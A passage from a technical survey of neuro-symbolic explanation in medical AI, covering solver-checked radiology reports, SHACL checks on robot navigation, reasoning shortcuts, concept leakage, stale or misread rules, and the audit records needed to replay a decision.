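The last two columns need care. The paper defines soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings support, and completeness as the share of forced diagnoses that the impression states. By those definitions Qwen3-VL-8B would score 0.944 and 0.428, the same as in the first two columns. The published scores fit different formulas:

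soundness = 1 − unsupported diagnoses / all pairs of a report and a diagnosis,

completeness = 1 − missed diagnoses / all pairs of a report and a diagnosis.

In most pairs, the report neither states nor implies the diagnosis, and these pairs raise both scores. With Qwen3-VL-8B's findings, an impression that stated no diagnosis would get a soundness of 1 and a completeness of about 0.78.

Singh and colleagues aim for a soundness of at least 0.99, a target they take from An and colleagues, who do define soundness over all decisions. An and colleagues chose that measure because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often any request will end in a wrong approval. A radiologist reading a diagnosis wants to know how likely that diagnosis is to have support, which the first column shows. Qwen3-VL-8B is the only model to reach 0.99, but it leaves out more than half of the diagnoses that its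 own findings entail. Llava-Vicuna-7B has a soundness of 0.956 even though most of its stated diagnoses lack support.

The test picks up a difference that the usual scores miss. MedGemma-27B was much more consistent than Lingshu-7B, even though it scored lower on ROUGE-L (0.126 versus 0.172), which measures how much wording a report shares with a radiologist's.

### Does filtering remove the false diagnoses?

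The solver can also work as a filter that deletes every unsupported diagnosis from the impression. Singh and colleagues write that it "provably eliminates unsupported hallucinations". If "unsupported" means not entailed by the translated findings and the rules, this is true by construction, and soundness after filtering would be exactly 1, because the filter keeps only entailed diagnoses.

In the paper's results, it lies between 0.931 and 0.978, probably because these scores compare the diagnoses with the image labels rather than with the findings. If so, the filter works as claimed, but many of the diagnoses it keeps are still wrong about the patient.

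For MedGemma-27B, filtering raised precision by 0.178 and lowered recall by 0.033 on NIH-CXR14, one of the two collections with labels. On the other, CheXpert, precision rose by only 0.002 and recall fell by 0.060. Working back from the published scores gives approximate counts for every 1,000 pairs of a report and a diagnosis:

| | Correct diagnoses stated | False diagnoses stated |
|---|---|---|
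| NIH-CXR14, before filtering | 33 | 50 |
| NIH-CXR14, after | 30 | 22 |
| CheXpert, before filtering | 29 | 70 |
| CheXpert, after | 17 | 40 |

On NIH-CXR14, the filter removed 56% of the false diagnoses and only 9% of the correct ones. This was the largest gain in precision among the 14 combinations of model and collection. On CheXpert, it removed 43% of the false diagnoses and 42% of the correct ones, so deleting diagnoses at random would have worked about as well.

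Singh and colleagues consider the loss of recall modest and clinically advantageous, because fewer false diagnoses mean fewer unnecessary procedures. That is hard to accept for CheXpert, where MedGemma-27B stated only about 14% of the labelled diagnoses before filtering and 8% afterwards. Marking unsupported diagnoses instead of deleting them would keep the information for the radiologist. The filter also doesn't add missed diagnoses to the impression, although the solver has already identified them.

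A filter like this can delete a correct diagnosis when the listed findings are incomplete. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes how radiologists often name a diagnosis without listing the smaller findings it implies. The paper's method adds those findings to a structured version of the report, using fixed pathways for 14 common diagnoses. Adding them before the solver runs would not work, because the solver would then check each diagnosis against findings inferred from that same diagnosis.

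### What the guarantee depends on

The solver's proof covers only the step from the translated findings and the rules to the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the other steps are correct.

The findings have to be true of the film. If the model reports a blunted angle that isn't there, Z3 will still certify the effusion. Singh and colleagues have the radiologist confirm the findings while the solver handles the deduction. This is a sensible division of work, but it leaves the radiologist with the part that is hardest for models. As with the X-ray chain in the first section, the proof also doesn't show that the model used its findings to reach the diagnosis.

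The translation into logic has to be correct too. Experts in formal verification checked 100 translations and found no errors. If the sample was random, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 120 reports in 4,000. Impressions also contain phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia", and a list of stated diagnoses cannot record that uncertainty.

An and colleagues reduce translation errors by having three language models translate the same text into logic and accepting the result only if a solver finds the translations equivalent. In 1,689 decisions about policy questions, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut the share of valid answers approved from 28.0% to 14.9%. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic,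 back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Both methods can miss a mistake that the language models make every time.

The knowledge base also has to be correct, and a solver can partly check this. Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019), in *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, used Z3 to examine clinical decision rules. This kind of check can expose conflicting rules, but clinicians still have to judge whether a rule is medically sound.

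### When silence counts as "no"

The last condition is the closed-world assumption, under which anything not stated is treated as false. Singh and colleagues adopt it because, in their view, if a radiologist's report doesn't mention a significant finding, the finding is absent.

In the example above, the closed-world assumption matters only for the pneumonia rule, which requires an opacity and *no* volume loss. A rule such as "a blunted angle means effusion" requires a finding to be present, so an unmentioned finding can never trigger it. If a report mentions an opacity but does not discuss volume, the assumption makes volume loss false, so the pneumonia rule applies and the solver certifies pneumonia. If the film does show volume loss and the model failed to report it, the omission counts as evidence for the diagnosis. An auditor can find this risk by searching the knowledge base for rules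 with "no" or "without" in their conditions. Alternatively, the system can leave unmentioned findings open, so that Z3 may treat them as true or false. Pneumonia would then be unsupported until someone recorded whether there was volume loss.

Evidence from real reports is mixed. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared CheXpert reports with radiologists' readings of the same films:

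| Finding | Films with the finding whose report omits it | Silent reports whose film has the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |

Findings that the reports didn't mention were usually absent, but the reports left out more than a third of the cases of cardiomegaly and atelectasis. One reason is that when a doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the report may cover only the tube. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that models trained on such reports learn to leave out the same findings. *CLEAR* (2025) adds that radiologists often don't write down negative findings, which makes an unmentioned finding ambiguous.

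Choosing a rule for how to treat unmentioned findings is better than leaving the interpretation to a language model. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, had one model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. Other models then judged single sentences using only the checklist. Some sentences, such as "no pleural effusion", denied a finding that the checklist did not mention and agreed with the X-ray's label. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of these sentences, MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%.

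Vosoughi and colleagues then applied a closed-world rule, entering every unmentioned finding as absent. Seven of the eight checking models now accepted at least 97% of these correct sentences, but they also accepted 90% to 98% of the sentences that denied a finding labeled as present. The rule makes checkers consistent, but it also makes them consistently wrong when a finding is present but unmentioned. A solver at least makes the assumption explicit, so a hospital can find it and change it.

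### Checking a robot's surroundings with SHACL

Other checkers test whether data have the required form and content, without drawing inferences from them. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for this. The current version dates from 2017, and *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft of its successor. SHACL checks a graph of three-part statements such as "robot1 – inside – zone3". A "shape" lists conditions that certain items in the graph must meet, and the checker reports every violation.

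The ontology reasoning in the first section filled in a heart finding's location when nobody had entered it, whereas a SHACL shape that requires a location reports the missing entry as an error. Both responses are useful, and a factory design called *KAPPS* (2026) uses ontology reasoning to add facts and SHACL to reject updates that would break a rule.

De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman apply SHACL to robot navigation in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*. A neural network labels the regions of a camera image, and a program turns them into statements about the robot, walls, people and zones. Fourteen shapes then check the scene. One reports a violation if the robot is inside a restricted zone, and another limits its speed to 0.5 metres per second in a caution zone.

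For each violation, a template lists the broken rule, the facts that broke it and the smallest change that would satisfy it. Every part of the text comes from a recorded fact or rule, because no language model writes it. The template can still mislead. In the paper's example, a robot enters a restricted zone at 1.28 metres per second, and the suggested remedy is to slow to 0.5. That may satisfy the speed rule, but the robot's presence in the zone would still be a violation.

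De Gasperis and colleagues report that over 95% of checks conformed to the rules and that each took at most 10 milliseconds. The conformance rate describes the scenes as the network labelled them, not the checker's accuracy. If the network misses a restricted zone, that zone is absent from the graph and the scene passes the check.

De Gasperis and colleagues also used the validated zones to steer the route planner away from danger. The robot's smallest distance from a hazard grew from 4.2 to 4.8 pixels, and planning time rose from 1,050 to 1,080 milliseconds. The checker described violations but did not reduce their rate, which stayed at 11.8%. The researchers explain that such small changes in the route do not affect whether a rule is broken.

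The test data are also unclear. De Gasperis and colleagues describe the GOOSE dataset as about 25,000 frames from indoor and semi-outdoor scenes, labelled as safe, caution or restricted. Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues, who created the dataset, report in *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (2023) that it has 10,000 labelled frames recorded outdoors from a car. Its 64 classes include gravel, hedges and traffic cones but no safety zones. Until someone explains where the zone labels came from, the conformance and violation figures deserve little weight.

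The speed is plausible for a small graph, particularly since the program rechecks only the statements that have changed. Not every system would be as fast. In *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (2026), loading a factory graph of about 27,800 statements took 4.89 seconds, most of it spent checking the whole graph with SHACL.

A fast check of the present state also cannot show what happens next. *RDFdL* (2026) gives the example of a machine that is switched off at a temperature of 185. SHACL can confirm that this reading fits the description of a hot, switched-off machine, but not that the machine can reach that state safely. *RDFdL* therefore adds proofs about how the system changes over time.

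## How can an explanation that obeys every rule still be wrong?

Checkers such as Z3 and SHACL take their input facts and rules as given. Every check can therefore pass even when a network's "opacity" output responds to something other than opacity, a concept score encodes information beyond the concept it is named for, or the rule itself is out of date. An auditor needs a different test for each failure.

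### Concepts that mean something else

Suppose a hospital wants a network to decide which patients to refer, using the rule "refer if finding A or finding B is present". The training data contain images and correct decisions, but nobody has labelled the findings, so the network has to learn what A and B look like from the decisions alone. It might learn them the wrong way round:

| Truly present | Network reports | Decision | Decision right? | Explanation right? |
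|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Do not refer | Yes | Yes |
| A only | B only | Refer | Yes | No |
| B only | A only | Refer | Yes | No |
| Both | Both | Refer | Yes | Yes |

Because every decision is right, nothing in training pushes the network to undo the swap. A solver would confirm that the reported finding entails a referral, but a patient who has only finding A would get a letter about finding B.

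This is a reasoning shortcut. Let g stand for the true findings, α(g) for the findings that the network reports when g is true, and β for the rule. The network has learned a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g.

The term "reasoning shortcut" appears in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), about systems that learn one task after another. Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* defined shortcuts as unintended optima. A network with a shortcut already has the best possible training score, unlike a badly trained network, which may improve with more examples.

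*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to count the shortcuts in a task. If M combinations of findings lead to the same decision, the network can report any of the M for each one, which gives Mᴹ possibilities. In the example, one combination leads to "do not refer" and three lead to "refer", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 ways to get every decision right. One of these also gets every finding right, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network reports "A only" for every patient it refers.

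This count assumes that the training data include all four combinations. If no patient has B alone, the network can report anything for that case, and the number of shortcuts rises to 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 35. More data of the same kind doesn't remove these shortcuts, and neither does building in the rule a different way. Marconato and colleagues explain that semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and the other designs they cover share the shortcuts because they all give the same answer once the concepts are certain.

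A model can satisfy the rule "pneumonia implies opacity" by never reporting pneumonia. This is mainly a risk when labels are scarce and the rules provide most of the training signal, according to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026).

A shortcut can do the most damage when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car whose network confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car still stops correctly every time, because the rule requires it to stop for either. If engineers then put the same network into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

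The 2024 benchmark suite rsbench measures this effect. One of its tasks is to add two handwritten digits when the network sees only the sums. Given only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums still come out right. Another task uses computer-generated traffic scenes, first with ordinary rules and then with the ambulance's rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports these F1 scores:

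| System | Sums | Digits | Driving actions | Driving concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (a network supplies facts to a logic program) | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck with a few concept labels | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

DeepProbLog got most sums right while misreading nearly every digit. The designers restricted the digit pairs to guarantee that shortcuts existed, so this result shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is. Marconato and colleagues say its frequency in real applications is hard to gauge.

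### What it costs to fix the meaning

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. A few labelled patients with A alone and B alone would expose the swap. In the worst case, though, experts would have to label every combination of findings, which is more than a million for 20 yes/no findings. The labels can also be poor. Skirzyński and colleagues examined the ten datasets that researchers use most often for concept models and found annotation errors or uncertainty in six and subjective concepts in eight.

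Prototypes reduce the number of labels needed, because experts label only a few examples of each concept and the network assigns a new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. If the images of each concept form a separate cluster, one labelled example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling everything. Medical findings that overlap or look very different from patient to patient may not form such clusters. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that existing prototype methods need a loss function designed by hand for each task.

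A hospital can also train the network on several decisions at once. Suppose it adds the rule "mark as urgent if A is present":

| Truly present | Refer | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| B only | Yes | No |
| A only | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Now only the last two rows share the same decisions, so 2² − 1 = 3 shortcuts are left instead of 26. The network can no longer swap A and B, but it may still be wrong about whether B accompanies A. A third decision that depends only on B would remove the remaining shortcuts. Every extra decision needs a correct label, and the decisions have to separate the right concepts. In the digit examples above, a network that learns sums and products together can still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, because neither result changes. Learning sums and which digit is larger prevents that swap, but the network can still read 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Learning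 all three leaves only the correct reading.

Extra rules can have the same effect. If a network confuses pedestrians with red lights, engineers can add a rule that a red and a green light never appear together. A pedestrian in front of a green light then exposes the confusion. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a procedure that finds the alternative meanings and adds constraints until no alternative remains. The procedure needs at most as many steps as there are alternatives. The paper also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Experts still have to confirm that each added constraint is true in the domain.

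A team can estimate the risk before training. When the training data covered every case, a counting tool in rsbench found 6 assignments of meaning that fit a three-input "and" rule. With a single training example, it found 48 or 336, depending on whether that example was positive or negative.

When no more labels or rules are available, a system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. A method called BEARS trains several networks to learn different concepts that fit the same labels. In the referral example, one network might learn the findings correctly and another might swap them. The two networks agree on a patient with neither finding, but they disagree on a patient with A alone, and their average probability for each finding is then 50%.

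The system has to represent the two possibilities jointly. If it stores only "50% A, 50% B" and treats the findings as independent, it assigns a 25% chance to the patient having neither, and the probability of referral drops from 100% to 75%. Using bears requires training 5 to 10 networks, and the concepts remain ambiguous. However, experts can label the doubtful concepts first, so they need to provide fewer labels.

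None of these remedies is reliable yet outside simple tasks. Researchers have tried four of them on real dashcam images, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut, according to Marconato and colleagues' overview. If the system also learns the rule, as the bottleneck models with learned weights or logic gates do, the number of possible shortcuts can grow enormously. Concept labels may then make the concepts accurate but leave the learned rule wrong.

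Large pre-trained models can avoid part of the problem because they learn what words such as "pedestrian" mean before the rule is applied. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a vision-language model recognises the concepts and a separate program applies the rule. This combination stayed accurate on images that differed from the training data. Larger models recognised concepts better but didn't necessarily reason better, which supports leaving the rule to the program. Marconato and colleagues expect pre-training to help but cite cases in which such models missed basic visual concepts, so a hospital would still need labelled test cases.

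### Scores that carry more than their names

Even a concept that matches every label can mislead, because the model passes on a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. In this invented example, half the spiculated nodules are malignant and so are half the smooth ones, so spiculation alone doesn't help with the diagnosis. But the encoder has learned to vary the score with the diagnosis, and the predictor picks the diagnosis that goes with the nearest score from training.

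| Nodule | Score | Answer | Score after a radiologist enters the truth | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated, malignant | 0.9 | Malignant | 1 | Malignant |
| Spiculated, benign | 0.6 | Benign | 1 | Malignant (wrong) |
| Smooth, malignant | 0.4 | Malignant | 0 | Benign (wrong) |
| Smooth, benign | 0.1 | Benign | 0 | Benign |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the spiculation concept is 100% accurate. All four diagnoses are also correct, but they rely on hidden information that has nothing to do with spiculation. When the radiologist enters the true spiculation value, that information is lost and two of them become wrong.

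Researchers define this concept leakage with mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y. A concept c leaks information about the answer y if its score ĉ satisfies

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y).

In the example, the true concept provides 0 bits of information about the diagnosis, but the score provides 1 bit, which is enough to determine it. A score can also leak information about another concept.

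One way to measure leakage is to compare the model with the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

Here that is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. This measure misses leakage in a model whose other errors keep it below the ceiling. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts that should matter least. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of those concepts and another on the model's scores for them, then compares their F1. If the scores of irrelevant concepts predict the answer well, they must contain other information. In one of the paper's examples, a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

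Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes this kind of leakage, but in the nodule example it would also cut accuracy to 50%. Real models show a similar trade-off. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with yes/no concepts started out far less accurate than the others and gained little from the first few corrections by simulated users, but became accurate once many concepts had been corrected. The paper's own method penalises surplus information during training, and its accuracy rose steadily with each group of corrected concepts.

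### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Concept lists are almost never complete, so a model restricted to the listed concepts has to ignore useful evidence in the image. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the extra part of the model holds whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error after every concept is replaced with its true value.

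The experiment used bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the species, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values and the new loss term identified 73.3%. Both models recognised the concepts about equally well, and the second also responded well to corrections. For a typical species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both models. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, so the model with unnamed values seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as a strict one.

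This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin a model, but weaker evidence about explanations, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. That is true if the explanation is meant to describe the bird, but an auditor needs to know how the model computed its answer. In a strict model, the auditor can recompute the answer from the displayed concepts, whereas in the leaky model the same list omits whatever information raised accuracy by 26 points.

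Partial explanations can still be useful. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. But that model had no unnamed values alongside its concepts.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, weakens the claim about corrections. It proves that a model can meet the condition about concept information exactly, come arbitrarily close to meeting the other, and still perform much worse when a user corrects its concepts. A correction changes the concept but not the unnamed values beside it, so the predictor may receive a combination that was not in its training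 data.

They also tested bird models with 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They called a step harmful if it left the average error higher than with no corrections. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but 91.2% of the orders included a harmful step. Adding a term that penalises any correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The largest average increase in error was already small, and the new term reduced it by 93%. Even so, a radiologist who has time to correct only three of 50 findings needs those three corrections to reduce the error.

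Leakage therefore seems acceptable in a tool that offers a second opinion, if the display shows how much of the answer came from outside the named concepts. It is much harder to accept when the list of concepts is the official reason for a decision that a patient may contest.

### Rules that are wrong, incomplete or out of date

A network can also learn the wrong concepts because the rule is wrong. Suppose doctors refer patients for findings A, B and C, but the rule omits C. A patient with only C appears in the training data as "refer". The network can match that decision only by reporting A or B, so it may learn to report A whenever it sees C. This is a reasoning shortcut, and every decision still looks right. If the hospital instead trains the network to recognise the concepts from expert labels and applies the rule afterwards, the system fails to refer the patient with C, which is worse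 for the patient but much easier to detect.

A correct rule can also fail if it has many conditions. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a sudoku checker that accepts a board only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. If the network misjudges each condition independently with probability ε, it rejects a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷. For ε = 1%, that is 24%. The explanation would name a specific row as invalid, and the rejection would follow logically from that. A clinical guideline with ten conditions, each judged correctly 95% of the time, would wrongly exclude 40% of the patients who meet it.

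An error in one axiom of an ontology can cause errors elsewhere. For example, an editor might add an axiom that a procedure on part of an organ is a procedure on the organ. This works for biopsies, because a biopsy of one lobe of the liver is a biopsy of the liver. But if the editor extends the axiom to all body parts, the program will also classify amputation of a finger as amputation of a hand. The ontology will still pass a consistency check, because no two statements contradict each other. In a terminology with 300,000 concepts, an error in one definition per thousand would mean 300 wrong definitions, and every concept below them in the hierarchy could inherit the mistake. After an edit, reviewers can have the program list every new conclusion, since "amputation of finger is an amputation of hand" is easier to recognise as wrong than the axiom behind it.

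Rules also go out of date. In 2017, American cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a reading of 135/85 now counts as high. An engineer can update a rule that the system applies at prediction time by editing one line, but if the rule was a soft constraint during training, the old threshold remains in the weights until someone retrains the network. A hidden shortcut is most likely to cause harm when a rule is edited, as in the ambulance example, so a team should check the concepts again before deploying the new rule.

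Some rules only become clear in use. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit office whose auditors discovered, while working with an AI model, that their written assessment criteria were inconsistent, and refined them. The paper proposes making this routine by having a person review the output, add any missing constraint and run the same case again. In the paper's formal version, this loop only adds constraints, and only to an organisation's own procedures, while laws and professional standards stay fixed. Real maintenance also has to remove rules, because an old threshold left beside a new one produces contradictions or, worse, two different answers, each supported by a rule.

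### Rules drafted by language models

Language models have made rules much easier to write. Translating text into logic, once a serious obstacle, now works well in some settings, including the radiology and policy checkers in the previous section. But a mistake in a drafted rule is more serious than one in a single translated report, because it affects every case the rule covers.

Many of the remaining errors probably begin in the guideline's wording. "Refer patients who are over 65 and have finding A or finding B" has two readings:

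- (over 65 and A) or B
- over 65 and (A or B)

Both translations of the rule are valid logic and fit the English. Translating the rule back and forth, or comparing several models' translations, may not reveal the problem, because every translation can contain the same misreading.

A solver can search for a patient on whom the two formulas disagree. They disagree on two of the eight combinations of age group, A and B, and in both the patient is 65 or younger and has finding B. A clinician who might overlook a misplaced bracket can easily say whether a 50-year-old with finding B needs a referral. This check only works if someone has thought of the second reading, or if different models have produced it. It also cannot show that the guideline itself is sound, so clinicians still have to compare the rule's decisions with their own on real cases.

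### Which test reveals which failure?

The tests differ mainly in what they need from experts, and several need no access to the network's internal workings.

| Failure | Test that would reveal it | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts swapped or merged | Compare reported and true concepts in cases where only one is present | Expert labels for those cases |
| Labels and rules that allow several meanings | Count the alternative meanings before training, or train several networks and see where they disagree | A formal rule and a list of the combinations in the data, or extra computing time |
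| Rule satisfied by never reporting its premise | Count how often the network reports each concept | Model outputs and a rough idea of the true frequency |
| Concept leakage | Check whether scores for irrelevant concepts predict the answer | Concept labels and access to the scores |
| Corrections that make the answer worse | Correct concepts one at a time, in many orders, and measure the error after each step | Concept labels and a way to enter corrections |
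| Missing exception | Apply the rule to the true concepts and compare its decisions with experts' decisions | Cases with both concepts and decisions labelled |
| Wrong axiom in an ontology | List the new conclusions after each edit | Domain experts to read the list |
| Outdated rule | Run reference cases from the current guideline | A maintained set of cases |
| Misread guideline | Have a solver find a case on which two translations disagree | Two independent translations and a clinician's answer |

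## What must be recorded so that an outsider can check an explanation later?

An auditor may examine a decision months after the hospital has retrained its network and edited its rules. Running the old X-ray again would only show how the current system handles it. To replay the original decision, the auditor needs the input, the model version, the measured concepts, the versions of the ontology and rules, the rules that fired, the human's action, and the time of each step.

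### A specimen record

This invented record uses the cardiomegaly rule, and the radiologist in it corrects the heart width.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Record 20417, chest X-ray, patient 88-3051 |
| Input | Image file, hash 7d1e…; view PA, from the file header |
| Model | HeartMeasure 3.2, hash of weights 9f2c…, software environment 14 |
| Measured concepts | Heart width 14.5 cm, chest width 25.0 cm, with the end points of both lines on the image |
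| Derived value | Ratio 0.58 |
| Ontology | Hospital imaging ontology, September 2026, hash c40b… |
| Rules | Rule file 12, hash 51aa… |
| Rule that fired | R7: if the view is PA and the ratio is above 0.5, report cardiomegaly. Source: hospital chest guideline, section 4 |
| Output | "Report cardiomegaly", 17 November 2026, 09:14:31 UTC |
| Human action | Radiologist 118 changed the heart width to 12.0 cm at 09:21:48. Reason: "outline included a fat pad" |
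| Recomputed result | Ratio 0.48; R7 did not fire; no cardiomegaly |
| Final decision | Radiologist 118 signed the report without cardiomegaly at 09:23:10 |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so the auditor can tell whether the archived image is the one the network read. Someone who can edit both the file and the record could still hide a change, so it helps to give an outside party a copy of the hashes.

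The auditor can then replay the case in three steps:

1. Run HeartMeasure 3.2 on the image and compare the widths with the stored ones.
2. Apply rule file 12 to the stored widths.
3. Enter the radiologist's correction and apply the rules again.

Step 1 is the hardest to do later because it needs the old weights and software. Rounding can also differ between processors, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference is acceptable. Steps 2 and 3 need only the stored values and the rule file, so they still work if nobody can run the old network.

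If the system had overwritten the 14.5 instead of recording both widths, the case would look like a correct measurement, and nobody could count how often the network mistakes a fat pad for part of the heart.

A record of one decision doesn't describe the whole system. The survey by Guo and colleagues treats traceability as one of three audit capabilities. It also lists datasheets, which give the origin and possible biases of the training data, and model cards, which report performance for different groups of people. An auditor should be able to use the model version in the record to find both.

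### Database queries as a trace

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Auditable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in Pathology*, built a system that writes part of its reasoning as database queries. It receives a small image of stained tissue, called a patch, and chooses a tissue type or cancer subtype from a list:

1. Existing programs find the cell nuclei, classify them, and measure features such as shape, texture and position. The system stores the results in tables, along with estimates of larger structures such as glands.
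2. Two language-model agents write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. One queries statistics for the whole patch and the other queries individual cells and structures.
3. Another agent compares the results with reference ranges for each diagnosis, rates each fit from "excellent" to "poor", and turns the ratings into a confidence score.
4. Separately, an ordinary image network classifies the patch. A final agent combines the two answers and writes the report.

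An invented query of this kind looks like this:

```sql
SELECT AVG(CASE WHEN cell_type = 'neoplastic' THEN 1.0 ELSE 0.0 END)
FROM nuclei
WHERE patch_id = 417;
```

The query computes the share of nuclei that the program labelled as tumour cells. If the table lists 300 nuclei for the patch and 180 have that label, the share is 0.60. A pathologist can rerun the query, list the 180 nuclei by position and look at them in the image. If 60 of them turn out to be immune cells, the true share is 0.40, and the pathologist can check whether that still fits the diagnosis.

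Cao and colleagues evaluated the system using 2,275 colorectal patches in six classes from µ-bench and 1,000 patches in seven subtypes from GADVR. They used 80% of each collection for training and 20% for testing.

| Version | µ-bench accuracy | GADVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given all measurements as text | 47.0% | 22.0% |
| Language model with SQL queries | 65.2% | 45.0% |
| Image network alone | 94.2% | 78.0% |
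| Full system | 96.5% | 83.5% |

The language model did about twice as well on GADVR with the queries as without them. Adding the query branch to the image network raised the number of correctly classified patches by about ten out of 455 on µ-bench and 11 out of 200 on GADVR. In one of these cases, the network classified a tubular tumour as papillary, but measurements from the queries, such as the share of tumour cells, fitted the tubular type. Accuracy may be lower on new patients, because Cao and colleagues split the data by patch, so patches from one patient could appear in both training and testing.

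The paper rates the full system's auditability as "full", which is too generous. On GADVR, the full system was right on 167 of the 200 test patches, while the query branch alone was right on only 90. So on at least 77 patches, the full system was right where the query branch alone was not. The diagnoses for those patches came from the image network, so an auditor could rerun every query without finding the reason for them. Cao and colleagues suggest flagging disagreements between the branches for review, which on GADVR would mean reviewing at least 77 of the 200 patches.

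The query branch has gaps too. Some reference ranges come from the training data, but the language model supplies others from memory, so a pathologist has no source to check those against. The queries also don't record why the agents chose these measurements, and other measurements might have favoured another diagnosis.

### Rules and training in one program

Belmonte, Bussi and colleagues (2026), in *VoxLogicA2*, put the rules, the training of the network and the evaluation into one program. The task is to outline a brain tumour and the swelling around it on an MRI scan, which consists of small cubes called voxels. The rule-based part has four steps:

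1. Remove the background, meaning the dark voxels that connect to the edge of the image through other dark voxels.
2. Replace each remaining voxel's brightness with its percentile rank within the brain, because scanners differ in absolute brightness.
3. Mark the brightest 7% of voxels as the core. Mark all voxels above a second, lower threshold as possible swelling. Smooth both areas.
4. Add to the core any possible swelling that touches it.

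The last step uses an operator from spatial logic, which describes how regions relate in space:

grow(A, B) = A or touch(B, A),

where touch(B, A) is true of a voxel in B if a path through B leads from it to A. Take a row of seven voxels with ranks 0.50, 0.90, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.40, and thresholds of 0.93 and 0.88. Without smoothing, the core is voxel 3, and voxels 2, 3, 4 and 6 pass the lower threshold. The program keeps voxels 2 to 4 and drops voxel 6, because the darker voxel 5 separates it from the core. A doctor who thinks voxel 6 belongs to the tumour can see exactly which condition excluded it.

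Researchers score an outline with the Dice index, which is twice the overlap of two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If an expert had marked voxels 2 to 5, the score would be 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86.

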